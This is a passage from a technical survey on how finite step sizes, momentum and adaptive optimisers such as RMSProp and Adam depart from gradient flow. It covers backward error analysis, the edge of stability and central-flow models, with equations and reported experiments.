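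Wang and colleagues found that momentum brought little benefit when they trained image classifiers from scratch on small to medium batches or fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large. With large batches, SGD with momentum stayed stable at high learning rates where plain SGD became unstable. This advantage shrank or vanished when they simulated continuous equations for both methods, which suggests that it came from the finite steps.

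Neither paper covers Adam, and the argument only partly applies to it, because the argument requires each update to be a weighted sum of past gradients and Adam divides that sum by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. When $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the denominator changes little over ten steps, so the argument still roughly holds. It fails for sign descent, since the sign of an average is not the average of the signs. In Orvieto and Gower's language models, adding momentum to sign descent closed most of its gap to Adam, a far larger gain than Wang and colleagues' results for SGD would suggest.

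### RMSProp with one step size or many

Part of RMSProp's rescaling is also harmless. Cohen and colleagues study a simplified version that divides the whole gradient by a single number:

$$\nu_t = \beta_2 \nu_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\nu_t}}\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

As long as the steps are small enough for training to be stable, meaning that the weights do not oscillate with growing size, a pair of differential equations describes this optimiser well:

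$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\nu}}\,\nabla L(w), \qquad \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\,\frac{d\nu}{dt} = \|\nabla L(w)\|^2 - \nu$$

Time is measured in steps, so $\eta$ appears in the first equation. The factor $\beta_2/(1-\beta_2)$ in the second equation makes the continuous average lag behind a steadily changing gradient by the same number of steps as the discrete average, which is 99 at $\beta_2 = 0.99$.

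The weights always move in the direction $-\nabla L(w)$, and $\nu$ affects only how fast. If we measure time with a clock $\tau$ that runs at the rate $d\tau/dt = \eta/\sqrt{\nu}$, the first equation becomes $dw/d\tau = -\nabla L(w)$, which is gradient flow. The optimiser therefore follows the same curve as gradient flow at a different speed. Cohen and colleagues add that it usually speeds up over time, like gradient flow with a learning rate that warms up. While training stays stable, a theorem about the path of gradient flow or its endpoint applies unchanged to this optimiser.

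Actual RMSProp gives each coordinate its own average:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\nu_i}}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}, \qquad \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\,\frac{d\nu_i}{dt} = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 - \nu_i$$

Each coordinate would now need its own rescaling of time, so no single rescaling turns these equations into gradient flow. For example, the loss $L = 50w_1^2 + \tfrac12 w_2^2$ has curvature 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Under gradient flow from $(1, 1)$, the weights shrink as $e^{-100t}$ and $e^{-t}$. By the time the first has halved, the second has fallen by only 0.7%, so the path runs almost parallel to the first axis before it turns. Under RMSProp from the same point, with each $\nu_i$ starting at the first squared gradient, the first coordinate's gradient and its denominator are both 100 times the second's, so the two weights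 take identical steps and the path is a straight line to the minimum.

Both methods reach $(0, 0)$ in this example because it is the only minimum. When many weight settings fit the data, a method that takes a different path can also end at a different setting, as Adam did in the earlier two-weight problem. The version with one shared step size would end where gradient flow does.

### Backward error analysis

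Even plain gradient descent departs from gradient flow, because it holds the gradient fixed throughout each step. Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving the gradient-flow equation. Numerical analysts usually measure how far the computed path strays from the true solution. In backward error analysis, they instead look for a slightly different equation whose exact solution passes through the computed points.

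Write $g$ for $\nabla L(w)$ and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient flow that starts at $w$ and runs for a time $\eta$ ends at

$$w - \eta g + \frac{\eta^2}{2} Hg + O(\eta^3)$$

The third term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient descent step ends at $w - \eta g$ and misses that term. Now try a modified flow, $dw/dt = -g + \eta f(w)$, with $f$ still unknown. After a time $\eta$ it reaches

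$$w - \eta g + \eta^2\left(f(w) + \frac12 Hg\right) + O(\eta^3)$$

This agrees with the gradient descent step if $f = -\tfrac12 Hg$. Since the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $2Hg$, the modified flow is itself a gradient flow, on the loss

$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this result for neural network training. The extra term penalizes large gradients, so gradient descent tends to follow paths with smaller gradients than gradient flow does. The penalty grows with the learning rate and is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of the original loss is still a minimum of the modified one, though training can reach a different minimum.

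The correction reduces the error in one step from order $\eta^2$ to order $\eta^3$. Theorists can add more correction terms, and *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) gives the general rule that $n$ terms leave an error of order $\eta^{n+2}$.

The one-dimensional loss $L = \tfrac12 Sw^2$ shows that the correction helps when $\eta S$ is small and fails when it is large. Gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta S$ at each step. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{-\eta S}$ and the modified flow by $e^{-\eta S - \eta^2S^2/2}$. At $\eta S = 0.1$ these factors are 0.9, 0.9048 and 0.9003, so the correction removes more than 90% of the error. At $\eta S = 1.9$, gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $-0.9$, so it crosses the minimum at every step and converges slowly, while the modified flow multiplies $w$ by 0.02 and predicts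 almost complete convergence in one step. When $\eta S$ exceeds 2, gradient descent diverges, but the modified flow predicts even faster convergence.

Adding more correction terms would not fix this, because in this example they form the power series for $\log(1 - \eta S)$, which converges only when $\eta S$ is below 1, half the value at which gradient descent becomes unstable. Barrett and Dherin also give an upper limit on the learning rates for which their approximation is good. The limit depends on the size of the gradient near the starting point and on how far around that point the gradient remains analytic, a strong form of smoothness. ReLU networks do not strictly meet that condition because the ReLU function has a corner at zero.

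*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that measuring the correction in a real network requires comparing a gradient descent step with gradient flow over the same elapsed time. Comparing the step with $-\eta\nabla L$ gives a difference of exactly zero, since that is the step. Simulating the flow with many smaller Euler steps is risky because those steps introduce an error of the same form as the one being measured.

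### A test of the squared-gradient penalty

Cohen and colleagues tested the penalty on a small image classifier trained by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. For a general loss, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, replaces $S$ in the example above, and the stability threshold at this learning rate is $2/0.01 = 200$. While the sharpness was below 200, the modified flow tracked gradient descent more closely than plain gradient flow did, in weights, loss and outputs on individual images. But plain gradient flow was already accurate there, so the improvement had little practical value.

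Once the sharpness reached the threshold, both flows drifted far from gradient descent, while the central flow stayed close. Cohen and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises in this oscillating regime, and they leave the penalty out of their central flows.

This result makes it harder to interpret some earlier evidence that finite steps help through an implicit penalty. Other researchers had added an explicit squared-gradient penalty to the loss and found that it helped full-batch training match the test performance of small-batch training. Cohen and colleagues point out that an explicit penalty also makes gradient descent unstable at lower sharpness. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty sized to imitate a learning rate of 0.04, the threshold falls from 200 to about 78, and their network's sharpness did level off near 78. They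 hypothesize that the flatter solutions could explain the better test performance. This possibility is a good reason not to treat experiments with explicit penalties as evidence about the implicit one.

Momentum may make the penalty more important. In the heavy-ball equation, once the early swings have died down, the velocity is close to $-g/(1-\beta)$ and the acceleration is close to $Hg/(1-\beta)^2$. Substituting the acceleration back in gives a modified loss of

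$$L(w) + \frac{\eta(1+\beta)}{4(1-\beta)^2}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

Plain gradient descent at the matching step size has a penalty coefficient of $\eta/(4(1-\beta))$, so momentum multiplies the penalty by $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, or 19 at $\beta = 0.9$. Kovachki and Stuart prove a modified loss of this form, though their printed constant seems to have a sign error, since it does not reduce to $\eta/4$ when $\beta = 0$. Two optimisers that follow the same path in the limit of small steps can therefore differ noticeably once the first correction is included. Cohen and colleagues accept that the penalty could matter with momentum even if it is negligible without it, but their test did not include momentum.

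### The correction for Adam

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023) applied backward error analysis to RMSProp and Adam in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*. Their correction involves a different measure of the gradient, its one-norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), slightly altered by the stability constant $\epsilon$. Depending on the hyperparameters and the stage of training, the correction either penalises this norm or hinders its reduction, and they describe the second case as typical.

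The sign of the effect depends on which of Adam's two averages is more out of date. If there is no noise, $\epsilon$ is negligible and training has run long enough for the averages to settle, the gradients in $m$ are on average $\beta_1/(1-\beta_1)$ steps old and the squared gradients in $v$ are $\beta_2/(1-\beta_2)$ steps old. At the default settings, these ages are 9 and 999 steps. When a coordinate's gradient has been shrinking, both averages are too large, but the excess in $v$ shortens the step by more than the excess in $m$ lengthens it, because $v$ is much more out of date. Adam therefore moves too slowly in coordinates whose gradients are shrinking and too fast in those whose gradients are growing, which works against a reduction in the one-norm.

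Expanding both averages to first order in $\eta$ makes this exact:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\frac{1}{|\partial_i L|}\left[\partial_i L + \eta\left(\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\partial_i \|\nabla L\|_1\right]$$

Here $\partial_i$ is the derivative with respect to $w_i$, and time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The coefficient of the one-norm term is $-990\eta$ at the default settings and $-10\eta$ with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which is now common for language models. The coefficient is zero when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, and the term becomes a penalty when $\beta_1 > \beta_2$.

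The stage of training matters because the age of $v$ no longer affects the correction once the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. The correction then becomes the squared-gradient penalty, with momentum's factor of 19, though $\epsilon$ rarely dominates in practice.

Without the correction, the equation is the continuous-time version of sign descent, so adding the correction brings it no closer to gradient flow. A theorem about gradient flow on a modified loss does not apply to the corrected equation, however the loss is modified.

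The correction can also be too large to trust. With $\eta = 0.001$ and the default $\beta$s, suppose a weight has been moving toward the minimum of a quadratic loss for thousands of steps. When it is 10 units away, the formula gives a speed about 10% below that of sign descent, which is close to what the averages themselves give. At one unit away, the formula predicts that the weight will almost stop. That prediction is wrong because the gradient has changed too much over the past thousand steps for a first-order expansion to describe it.

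RMSProp may also spend little time in the regime where such expansions apply. Cohen and colleagues report that it usually begins to oscillate early in training, often sooner than gradient descent, partly because $\nu$ falls as the gradients shrink, which lengthens its steps. In one of their runs, on a small set of photographs, the oscillation began just before step 500.

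## Large steps, oscillation and the edge of stability

The corrections in the previous section work while the learning rate times the curvature stays small. But in full-batch training of neural networks, the curvature usually rises until the steps are about as large as they can be without becoming unstable. Training then enters the oscillating regime, where gradient flow fails even for plain gradient descent.

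### The largest stable step

Gradient descent on the one-dimensional loss $L = \tfrac12 Sw^2$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta S$ at each step. The weight converges to zero only if this factor lies between $-1$ and 1, which requires the curvature $S$ to be below $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200. With a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the weight by $-0.5$, so it crosses the minimum every time but still converges. With a curvature of 250, the factor is $-1.5$, and after ten steps the weight is about 58 times as large as at the start. At this same curvature, gradient flow multiplies the weight by $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08, over the time of one step. Gradient flow shrinks the weight smoothly at any positive curvature.

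On a quadratic loss, gradient descent evolves independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so it diverges if the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) exceeds $2/\eta$. A natural guess is that training works because the sharpness of a real network stays below that value.

### A vision transformer at the threshold

Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer (a network that reads an image as a sequence of patches) on part of CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent, with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose from the start and reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic calculation predicts. These oscillations grew large enough to raise the training loss.

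The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the sharpness quickly fell below 200, the oscillations shrank, and the sharpness began to rise again. This cycle repeated for the rest of training. At about step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached 200, and the weights then oscillated in two directions at once. The loss often rose from one step to the next but fell over the long run.

Cohen and others named this regime the edge of stability in 2021. The initial rise in sharpness is called progressive sharpening, and it still has no accepted explanation.

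Gradient flow tracked the transformer closely until about step 2,900, then drifted away. Whether this happens depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, the sharpness threshold would be 2,000, and a network whose sharpness stayed below that would follow gradient flow closely throughout training. But larger learning rates usually train faster with full batches, so practitioners have a reason to choose rates at which gradient flow fails.

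### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

A second-order approximation of the loss cannot explain the recovery, because it treats the curvature as constant. The explanation needs the third-order term. Suppose the weights are at $\bar w + xu$, where $\bar w$ is the centre of the oscillation, $u$ is the top eigenvector of the Hessian (of length 1) and $x$ is the current displacement. Expanding the gradient around the centre gives

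$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) = \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S(\bar w)\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w) + O(x^3)$$

The first term is the gradient that gradient flow would follow from $\bar w$. The second term causes the bouncing, and its sign flips whenever $x$ changes sign. The third depends on $x^2$, so it points the same way on both sides of the valley. A gradient step subtracts this term, so it also moves a small step downhill on the sharpness, with step size $\tfrac12\eta x^2$. Larger swings make this effect stronger, which is why the sharpness drops suddenly once the swings have grown.

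A loss with three weights makes this concrete. It simplifies an example that Berthier (2026) uses in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

$$L(x, y, z) = \tfrac12 y x^2 - 0.01\,y - 0.01\,z$$

The loss has a valley whose floor is $x = 0$, and the curvature across the valley is $y$. Along the floor, gradient flow increases $y$ and $z$ at the same rate, so the valley narrows as the weights advance. Gradient descent changes $y$ by $\eta(0.01 - \tfrac12 x^2)$ at each step. If $x$ swings between $0.2$ and $-0.2$, this change is negative at both ends, and the curvature falls. If $x$ swings between $0.1$ and $-0.1$, the curvature rises. The curvature stays constant on average when $x^2$ averages 0.02, with swings of about 0.14.

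### The central flow of gradient descent

The oscillations are often chaotic when several directions are unstable, but the central flow tracks only the average position. Averaged over the oscillation, $x$ is zero and $x^2$ has some value $\sigma^2$. The second term of the expansion therefore drops out, and the centre moves according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

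with time measured in steps. To find $\sigma^2$, Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$ once it gets there. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \eta\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle - \tfrac12\eta\,\sigma^2\,\|\nabla S\|^2$$

Setting this to zero leaves one possible value:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

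In the three-weight example, $\nabla S$ on the valley floor is $(0, 1, 0)$ and $-\nabla L$ is $(0, 0.01, 0.01)$, so $\sigma^2 = 0.02$, the same value as before.

Substituting this value into the flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[I - \frac{\nabla S\,\nabla S^\top}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\right]\nabla L(w)$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness, so the central flow is a projected gradient flow. It behaves like gradient flow until it reaches the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, and then moves along that boundary. If the loss gradient starts to point back into the region, $\sigma^2$ becomes zero and ordinary gradient flow resumes. In the example with $\eta = 0.01$, $y$ stops at 200 while $z$ keeps growing at its old rate, whereas gradient flow would increase both forever.

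In the central flow, the learning rate therefore sets the speed, as it does in gradient flow, and also limits the region that training can reach by capping the sharpness. Doubling the learning rate doubles the speed and halves the maximum sharpness.

When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2$, and the extra term becomes $\tfrac12\nabla\langle H(w), \Sigma\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices. Cohen and colleagues determine $\Sigma$ uniquely by requiring that no eigenvalue rise past $2/\eta$, that the oscillation stay within the directions at the threshold, and that $\Sigma$ be a valid covariance matrix. In the transformer run, the resulting variances closely matched the averaged size of the actual oscillations, even with three directions unstable at once.

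The central flow also explains why a jagged loss curve can accompany steady progress. The loss along the flow never rises, but the actual weights oscillate across the valley, which raises their loss by about $\sigma^2/\eta$ on average when one direction is unstable. In the three-weight example, the difference is $0.02/0.01 = 2$. The flow also reduces the loss more slowly than gradient flow would from the same point (half as fast in the example), because it follows only part of the gradient.

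The boundary can change which solution training reaches, as well as the path it takes. *Rod Flow* (2026) illustrates this with the loss $\sqrt{1 + (xy)^2}$, which has its minima along both axes. The minimum at $(0, a)$ has sharpness $a^2$. Gradient flow from $(0.1, 20)$ ends very near $(0, 20)$, where the sharpness is 400. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 cannot converge there. It oscillates across the $y$-axis while $y$ slowly falls to about 14, where the sharpness is about 200. Both end points have the same loss, so a theorem about which minimum gradient flow converges to would be wrong for gradient descent here, even though there is no noise or rescaling.

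### A derivation by separating timescales

The derivation above is heuristic. It averages an oscillation over an unspecified length of time, and it takes the stable value of the sharpness from experiments. The usual way to justify a flow, letting the learning rate $\eta$ go to zero, does not work here because $2/\eta$ then grows without limit and training never reaches the edge of stability.

Berthier proposes a different limit, in which the learning rate $\eta$ stays fixed and the loss is $g + \delta h$. Here $g$ forms a valley with a flat floor, $h$ supplies a slope along it, and $\delta$ is small. Gradient descent then has three timescales. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles around the threshold $2/\eta$ over roughly $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ steps, and the weights drift along the floor over roughly $1/\delta$ steps. For $\delta = 0.0001$, the last two are about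 100 and 10,000 steps. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the path approaches the central flow, which is gradient flow on $h$ confined to the part of the floor where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$.

Berthier presents his results as strongly supported conjectures, not theorems, because his method matches terms of equal size without bounding the remainder. He must also assume that the limiting path stays in the stable part of the valley, and he notes that artificial losses can violate this assumption.

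The three-weight example shows how that can happen. While $y$ is below 200, every step shrinks $x$, so $x$ may be extremely small by the time $y$ reaches the threshold. The swings in $x$ then take a long time to grow back, and $y$ can rise far past 200 in the meantime. Berthier's version includes a term in $x$ that keeps pushing the weights away from $x = 0$. In Cohen and colleagues' transformer, the sharpness stopped rising and began to fall close to the threshold, so this failure may be rare in practice, but no theorem rules it out.

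### RMSProp with a shared step size

Gradient descent at the edge has only one way to become stable again, which is to move to a flatter place. RMSProp can also shorten its steps. In the version with one shared step size of $\eta/\sqrt{\nu}$, the weights begin to oscillate when $S/\sqrt{\nu}$ exceeds $2/\eta$. The oscillation reduces $S$ through the third-order term, as before. It also makes the gradients larger, which raises $\nu$. Together the two effects hold $S/\sqrt{\nu}$ near $2/\eta$, and rearranging gives

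$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\nu}} = \frac{2}{S(w)}$$

The right-hand side is the largest stable step size for gradient descent at the current weights. If the sharpness is 400, the step size averages 0.005, whatever learning rate the user chose. RMSProp reaches this value without computing a second derivative.

The learning rate still matters, because it affects how strongly training avoids sharp regions. At the edge, the central flow of this version is

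$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{2}{S(w)}\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

and holding $S/\sqrt{\nu}$ constant fixes the variance at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta_2\,\langle -\nabla L, \nabla S\rangle + (1-\beta_2)\left[S^2/4 - \|\nabla L\|^2/\eta^2\right]}{\tfrac12\beta_2\,\|\nabla S\|^2 + (1-\beta_2)\,S^2/\eta^2}$$

This is the formula for gradient descent when $\beta_2 = 1$, and it is approximately $\eta^2/4$ when $\beta_2 = 0$. Between those values, a higher learning rate always increases $\sigma^2$ and with it the penalty on sharpness.

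Cohen and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by training a Mamba network (a sequence model without attention) on a small sorting task. They compared the central flow at two learning rates with an altered flow that kept the step size of $2/S$ but removed the penalty. The flows with the stronger penalty reduced the loss more slowly at first, but later overtook the altered flow because they had moved into flatter regions, where $2/S$ was larger. A higher learning rate therefore speeds up this optimiser indirectly, by leading it to regions where it can take longer steps.

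The penalty also changes the direction of motion, so at the edge of stability this version of RMSProp no longer follows the same curve as gradient flow.

### RMSProp with a step size for each coordinate

Ordinary RMSProp divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own $\sqrt{\nu_i}$, so stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian with row $i$ divided by $\sqrt{\nu_i}$. Its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness, and it too settles near $2/\eta$. The central flow is

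$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\nu_i}}\left[\partial_i L + \tfrac12\,\partial_i\langle H, \Sigma\rangle\right], \qquad \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\,\frac{d\nu_i}{dt} = (\partial_i L)^2 + \frac{4\nu_i}{\eta^2}\,\Sigma_{ii} - \nu_i$$

The middle term of the second equation is the oscillation's contribution to the average squared gradient. Without $\Sigma$, the equations reduce to the stable equations of the previous section.

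Many different sets of $\nu_i$ could keep training stable at a given point, and the set that RMSProp uses depends on its history. In experiments, however, the $\nu_i$ usually approached values that depended only on the current weights. Cohen and colleagues show that the corresponding step sizes $s_i = \eta/\sqrt{\nu_i}$ solve an optimisation problem:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_i \frac{1}{s_i} + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\sum_i s_i\,(\partial_i L)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad H \preceq 2\,\operatorname{diag}(1/s_i)$$

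The constraint requires the steps to be stable. The first sum favours long steps, and the second favours short steps where the gradient is large.

If the Hessian happens to be diagonal, with curvature $h_i > 0$ in coordinate $i$, the problem splits into one small problem per coordinate, and the solution is

$$s_i = \min\left(\frac{2}{h_i},\ \frac{\eta}{|\partial_i L|}\right)$$

When the second value is smaller, the coordinate moves by exactly $\eta$ per step, as in sign descent. When the first is smaller, curvature limits the step. In this special case, RMSProp is sign descent with a cap on the steps that would be unstable. The Hessians of real networks are far from diagonal, so the trade-offs between coordinates are more complicated, but the example shows how an algorithm that uses only gradients can depend on second derivatives.

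This dependence is not always an advantage. Along RMSProp's central flow, these step sizes usually reduced the loss faster than gradient descent would have with its largest stable step, but there were exceptions, especially at small learning rates. Dropping the second sum from the problem would have given better step sizes. RMSProp also benefited from its curvature penalty. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the flow for a residual network, training entered sharper regions, took shorter steps and slowed down.

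### How accurate the central flows are

Cohen and colleagues ran each optimiser and its central flow from the same initial weights. They used six kinds of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, on part of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task, with both squared error and cross-entropy loss. The distance in weight space between the optimiser and the central flow generally stayed small, and far smaller than the distance between the optimiser and the stable flow (gradient flow, in the case of gradient descent). The central flow also matched the smoothed loss curves, and its outputs on individual examples generally matched those of the trained network, whereas the stable flow's outputs differed.

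The comparison of outputs is the most relevant to whether gradient flow is a good enough model. It shows that finite steps alone can change what a network computes during training. It doesn't establish how much they change the finished network's behaviour on new data, which is outside the paper's scope.

The central flow's errors grow with the learning rate. For one convolutional network, the flow still predicted the loss curve at the highest rate tested, but its prediction of the network's output on a test image had visibly drifted from the actual output. At very high rates gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. Cross-entropy gives larger errors than squared error, partly because it more often produces large spikes and partly because terms beyond third order matter more. Activation functions with corners, such as ReLU, also reduce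 accuracy. RMSProp's flow is somewhat less accurate than gradient descent's, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to fail when $\beta_2$ is close to zero, so it does not cover plain sign descent, the case $\beta_2 = 0$.

Simulating a central flow also takes a lot of computation, because each small step requires the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and the gradients of their eigenvalues. All of these tests therefore used small networks.

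*Edge Flow* (2026) describes an alternative in which the size of the swings has its own differential equation. The swings then lag behind the sharpness, which reproduces the overshoot seen when real training first reaches the edge. A central flow misses this overshoot because it holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$. Both flows tracked gradient descent well on a convolutional network, but their weights stayed closer to each other than to those of gradient descent. This suggests that the flows share an error that modeling the swings better would not remove.

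### Adam's threshold

Momentum raises the threshold, and a short calculation shows by how much. At the boundary between stability and divergence on a one-dimensional quadratic, the weight alternates between $w$ and $-w$, so its gradient alternates between $Sw$ and $-Sw$. An average that follows $m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t$ then alternates too, with $m_{t-1} = -m_t$, and solving for it gives

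$$m_t = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,g_t$$

At $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the average is only one nineteenth of the gradient, because successive gradients nearly cancel. The step $\eta m_t$ has to carry the weight from $w$ to $-w$, a distance of $2w$, so the curvature at the boundary is

$$S = \frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta} = \frac{38}{\eta}$$

Adam also divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon$, so the relevant curvature is that of the preconditioned Hessian. This argument treats the denominator as fixed, although Adam changes it at every step. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested this approximation by training a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam at various settings of the learning rate and both $\beta$s. The preconditioned sharpness settled at the predicted value each time, even with $\beta_2 = 0.9$, where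 the denominator changes quickly. The same happened with convolutional and residual networks, and with AdamW and several other adaptive optimisers, each of which settled at or just above its own threshold. At extremely small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off below the threshold.

| Optimiser | Quantity that settles | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | $2/\eta$ |
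| Gradient descent with averaged momentum, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | Sharpness | $38/\eta$ |
| RMSProp | Preconditioned sharpness | $2/\eta$ |
| Adam, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | Preconditioned sharpness | $38/\eta$ |

The threshold for gradient descent confines training to a fixed region of weight space, but Adam isn't confined this way because it can satisfy its threshold by changing the denominator. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found a repeating cycle in 200 steps of training at a small learning rate. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold, the weights oscillated, the large gradients raised $v$, and the preconditioned sharpness fell back. The ordinary sharpness rose throughout. At a larger learning rate, the weights instead moved to a region with lower curvature.

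As a result, Adam can end at much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum. When both methods took about the same number of steps to train, Adam's solution was sharper, although momentum with a small learning rate found sharper solutions than Adam with a large one. For a residual network trained with Adam on CIFAR-100 to a fixed loss, a small $\eta$ or $\beta_2$ gave a sharper solution, and flatter solutions generalised better.

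This can be true even though later work found that RMSProp avoids high curvature, because the central flow contains both a curvature penalty and an adjustable denominator. A higher learning rate strengthens the penalty, which fits the observation that Adam finds flatter solutions at higher learning rates. Still, the gradient descent rule that training stays where the sharpness is below $2/\eta$ does not carry over to Adam.

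### What drives Adam to the edge

Adam can reach the edge of stability even on a quadratic loss, whose curvature never changes, whereas gradient descent reaches it only if the network's curvature rises. As RMSProp approaches the minimum of $\tfrac12 Sw^2$, the gradients shrink and $v$ shrinks with them, so the steps become longer relative to the gradient until they are too long to be stable. The weight then overshoots, and the gradients and $v$ grow again. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the two effects balance when the weight jumps between $\eta/2$ and $-\eta/2$, whereas the stable flow would have taken it to zero.

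Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, prove versions of this feedback for Adam with momentum. They argue that the preconditioned sharpness isn't quite the quantity that Adam regulates. A direction in which the gradient is always zero has a shrinking $v$ and hence a huge preconditioned curvature, but it has no effect on training because the weights never move along it. They therefore measure curvature along the direction in which the gradient points:

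$$W = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\;\eta\;\frac{g^\top D^{-1} H D^{-1} g}{g^\top D^{-1} g}$$

Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of Adam's denominators, and the first factor rescales the result so that the threshold is 2 for any $\beta_1$. Without momentum, a step on a quadratic loss raises the loss if and only if $W > 2$. In a residual network trained without momentum, the preconditioned sharpness stayed well above its threshold while $W$ stayed close to 2.

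For a quadratic loss with curvature in only one direction, Fong and Yang prove that Adam with its default $\beta$s cannot keep $W$ below about 1.99 indefinitely if $\epsilon$ is small enough. Their result for $W$ above 2 is less complete, because they find starting states from which the weights converge even though $W$ stays above 2. For general losses, their theorem covers only the case without momentum.

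The theory also predicts that successive gradients near the edge should point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang found such reversals in full-batch training of many networks. The largest was the language model GPT-2 medium, trained on 64 fixed sequences. The loss often fell smoothly through long stretches in which the gradient reversed at almost every step. Averaging the weights of two successive steps usually gave a lower loss than either, as expected if the weights were bouncing across a valley while slowly moving along it. The GPT-2 experiment is far from normal language-model training, but it suggests that the oscillation is not limited to small image classifiers.

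*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes sudden jumps in the loss to the same instability and finds that curvature along the gradient is the better warning sign.

### Central flows for Adam

Cohen and colleagues' central flows stop at RMSProp. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extend them to momentum and Adam. They start from a function of two successive sets of weights,

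$$A(w, w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|w - w'\|^2$$

Setting the function's derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w' = w - \eta\nabla L(w)$, a gradient descent step from $w$ to $w'$. Setting the other derivative to zero gives a step from $w'$ back to $w$. Both derivatives are therefore zero exactly when gradient descent stays at one point or alternates forever between two. For gradient descent, replacing the loss in this function with a local quadratic approximation and requiring the oscillation to persist recovers the central flow of Cohen and colleagues. A similar construction that also tracks the momentum average gives central flows for Adam and AdamW.

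The same function yields a second model, rod flow, which tracks the midpoint of two successive positions and the displacement between them. Rod flow averages only over the jumps from step to step, so it still shows the sharpness cycling when training first reaches the edge, whereas a central flow averages over those cycles too. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, also applied rod flow to Adam. The newer version corrects an error that affected how well the original tracked the approach to the edge.

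In a test on a fully connected network with AdamW, both flows followed the weights more closely than the stable flow did, and the preconditioned sharpness settled at the right value. Regis and Chewi report similar results for other networks. The AdamW run used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of Adam's default. Cohen and colleagues' central flows lose accuracy as the learning rate rises, so this is a fairly easy test. The result still counters the objection that central flows cannot handle momentum.

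### Batches instead of the full dataset

Central flows assume exact gradients, but some evidence about Adam's threshold comes from ordinary minibatch training. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet at three batch sizes. The preconditioned sharpness rose almost to the threshold of $38/\eta$ with the largest batch size and stayed lower with the smaller ones.

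They also trained transformers to translate from English to German while gradually increasing the learning rate over the first 40,000 steps, which lowered the threshold. With batches of 10,240, the preconditioned sharpness rose until it met the falling threshold and then followed it down. With batches of 1,024, it followed a similar path slightly below the threshold. The full-batch threshold is therefore roughly an upper limit in minibatch training, but it doesn't determine where below that limit the curvature will settle, because sampling noise also pushes training toward flatter regions.

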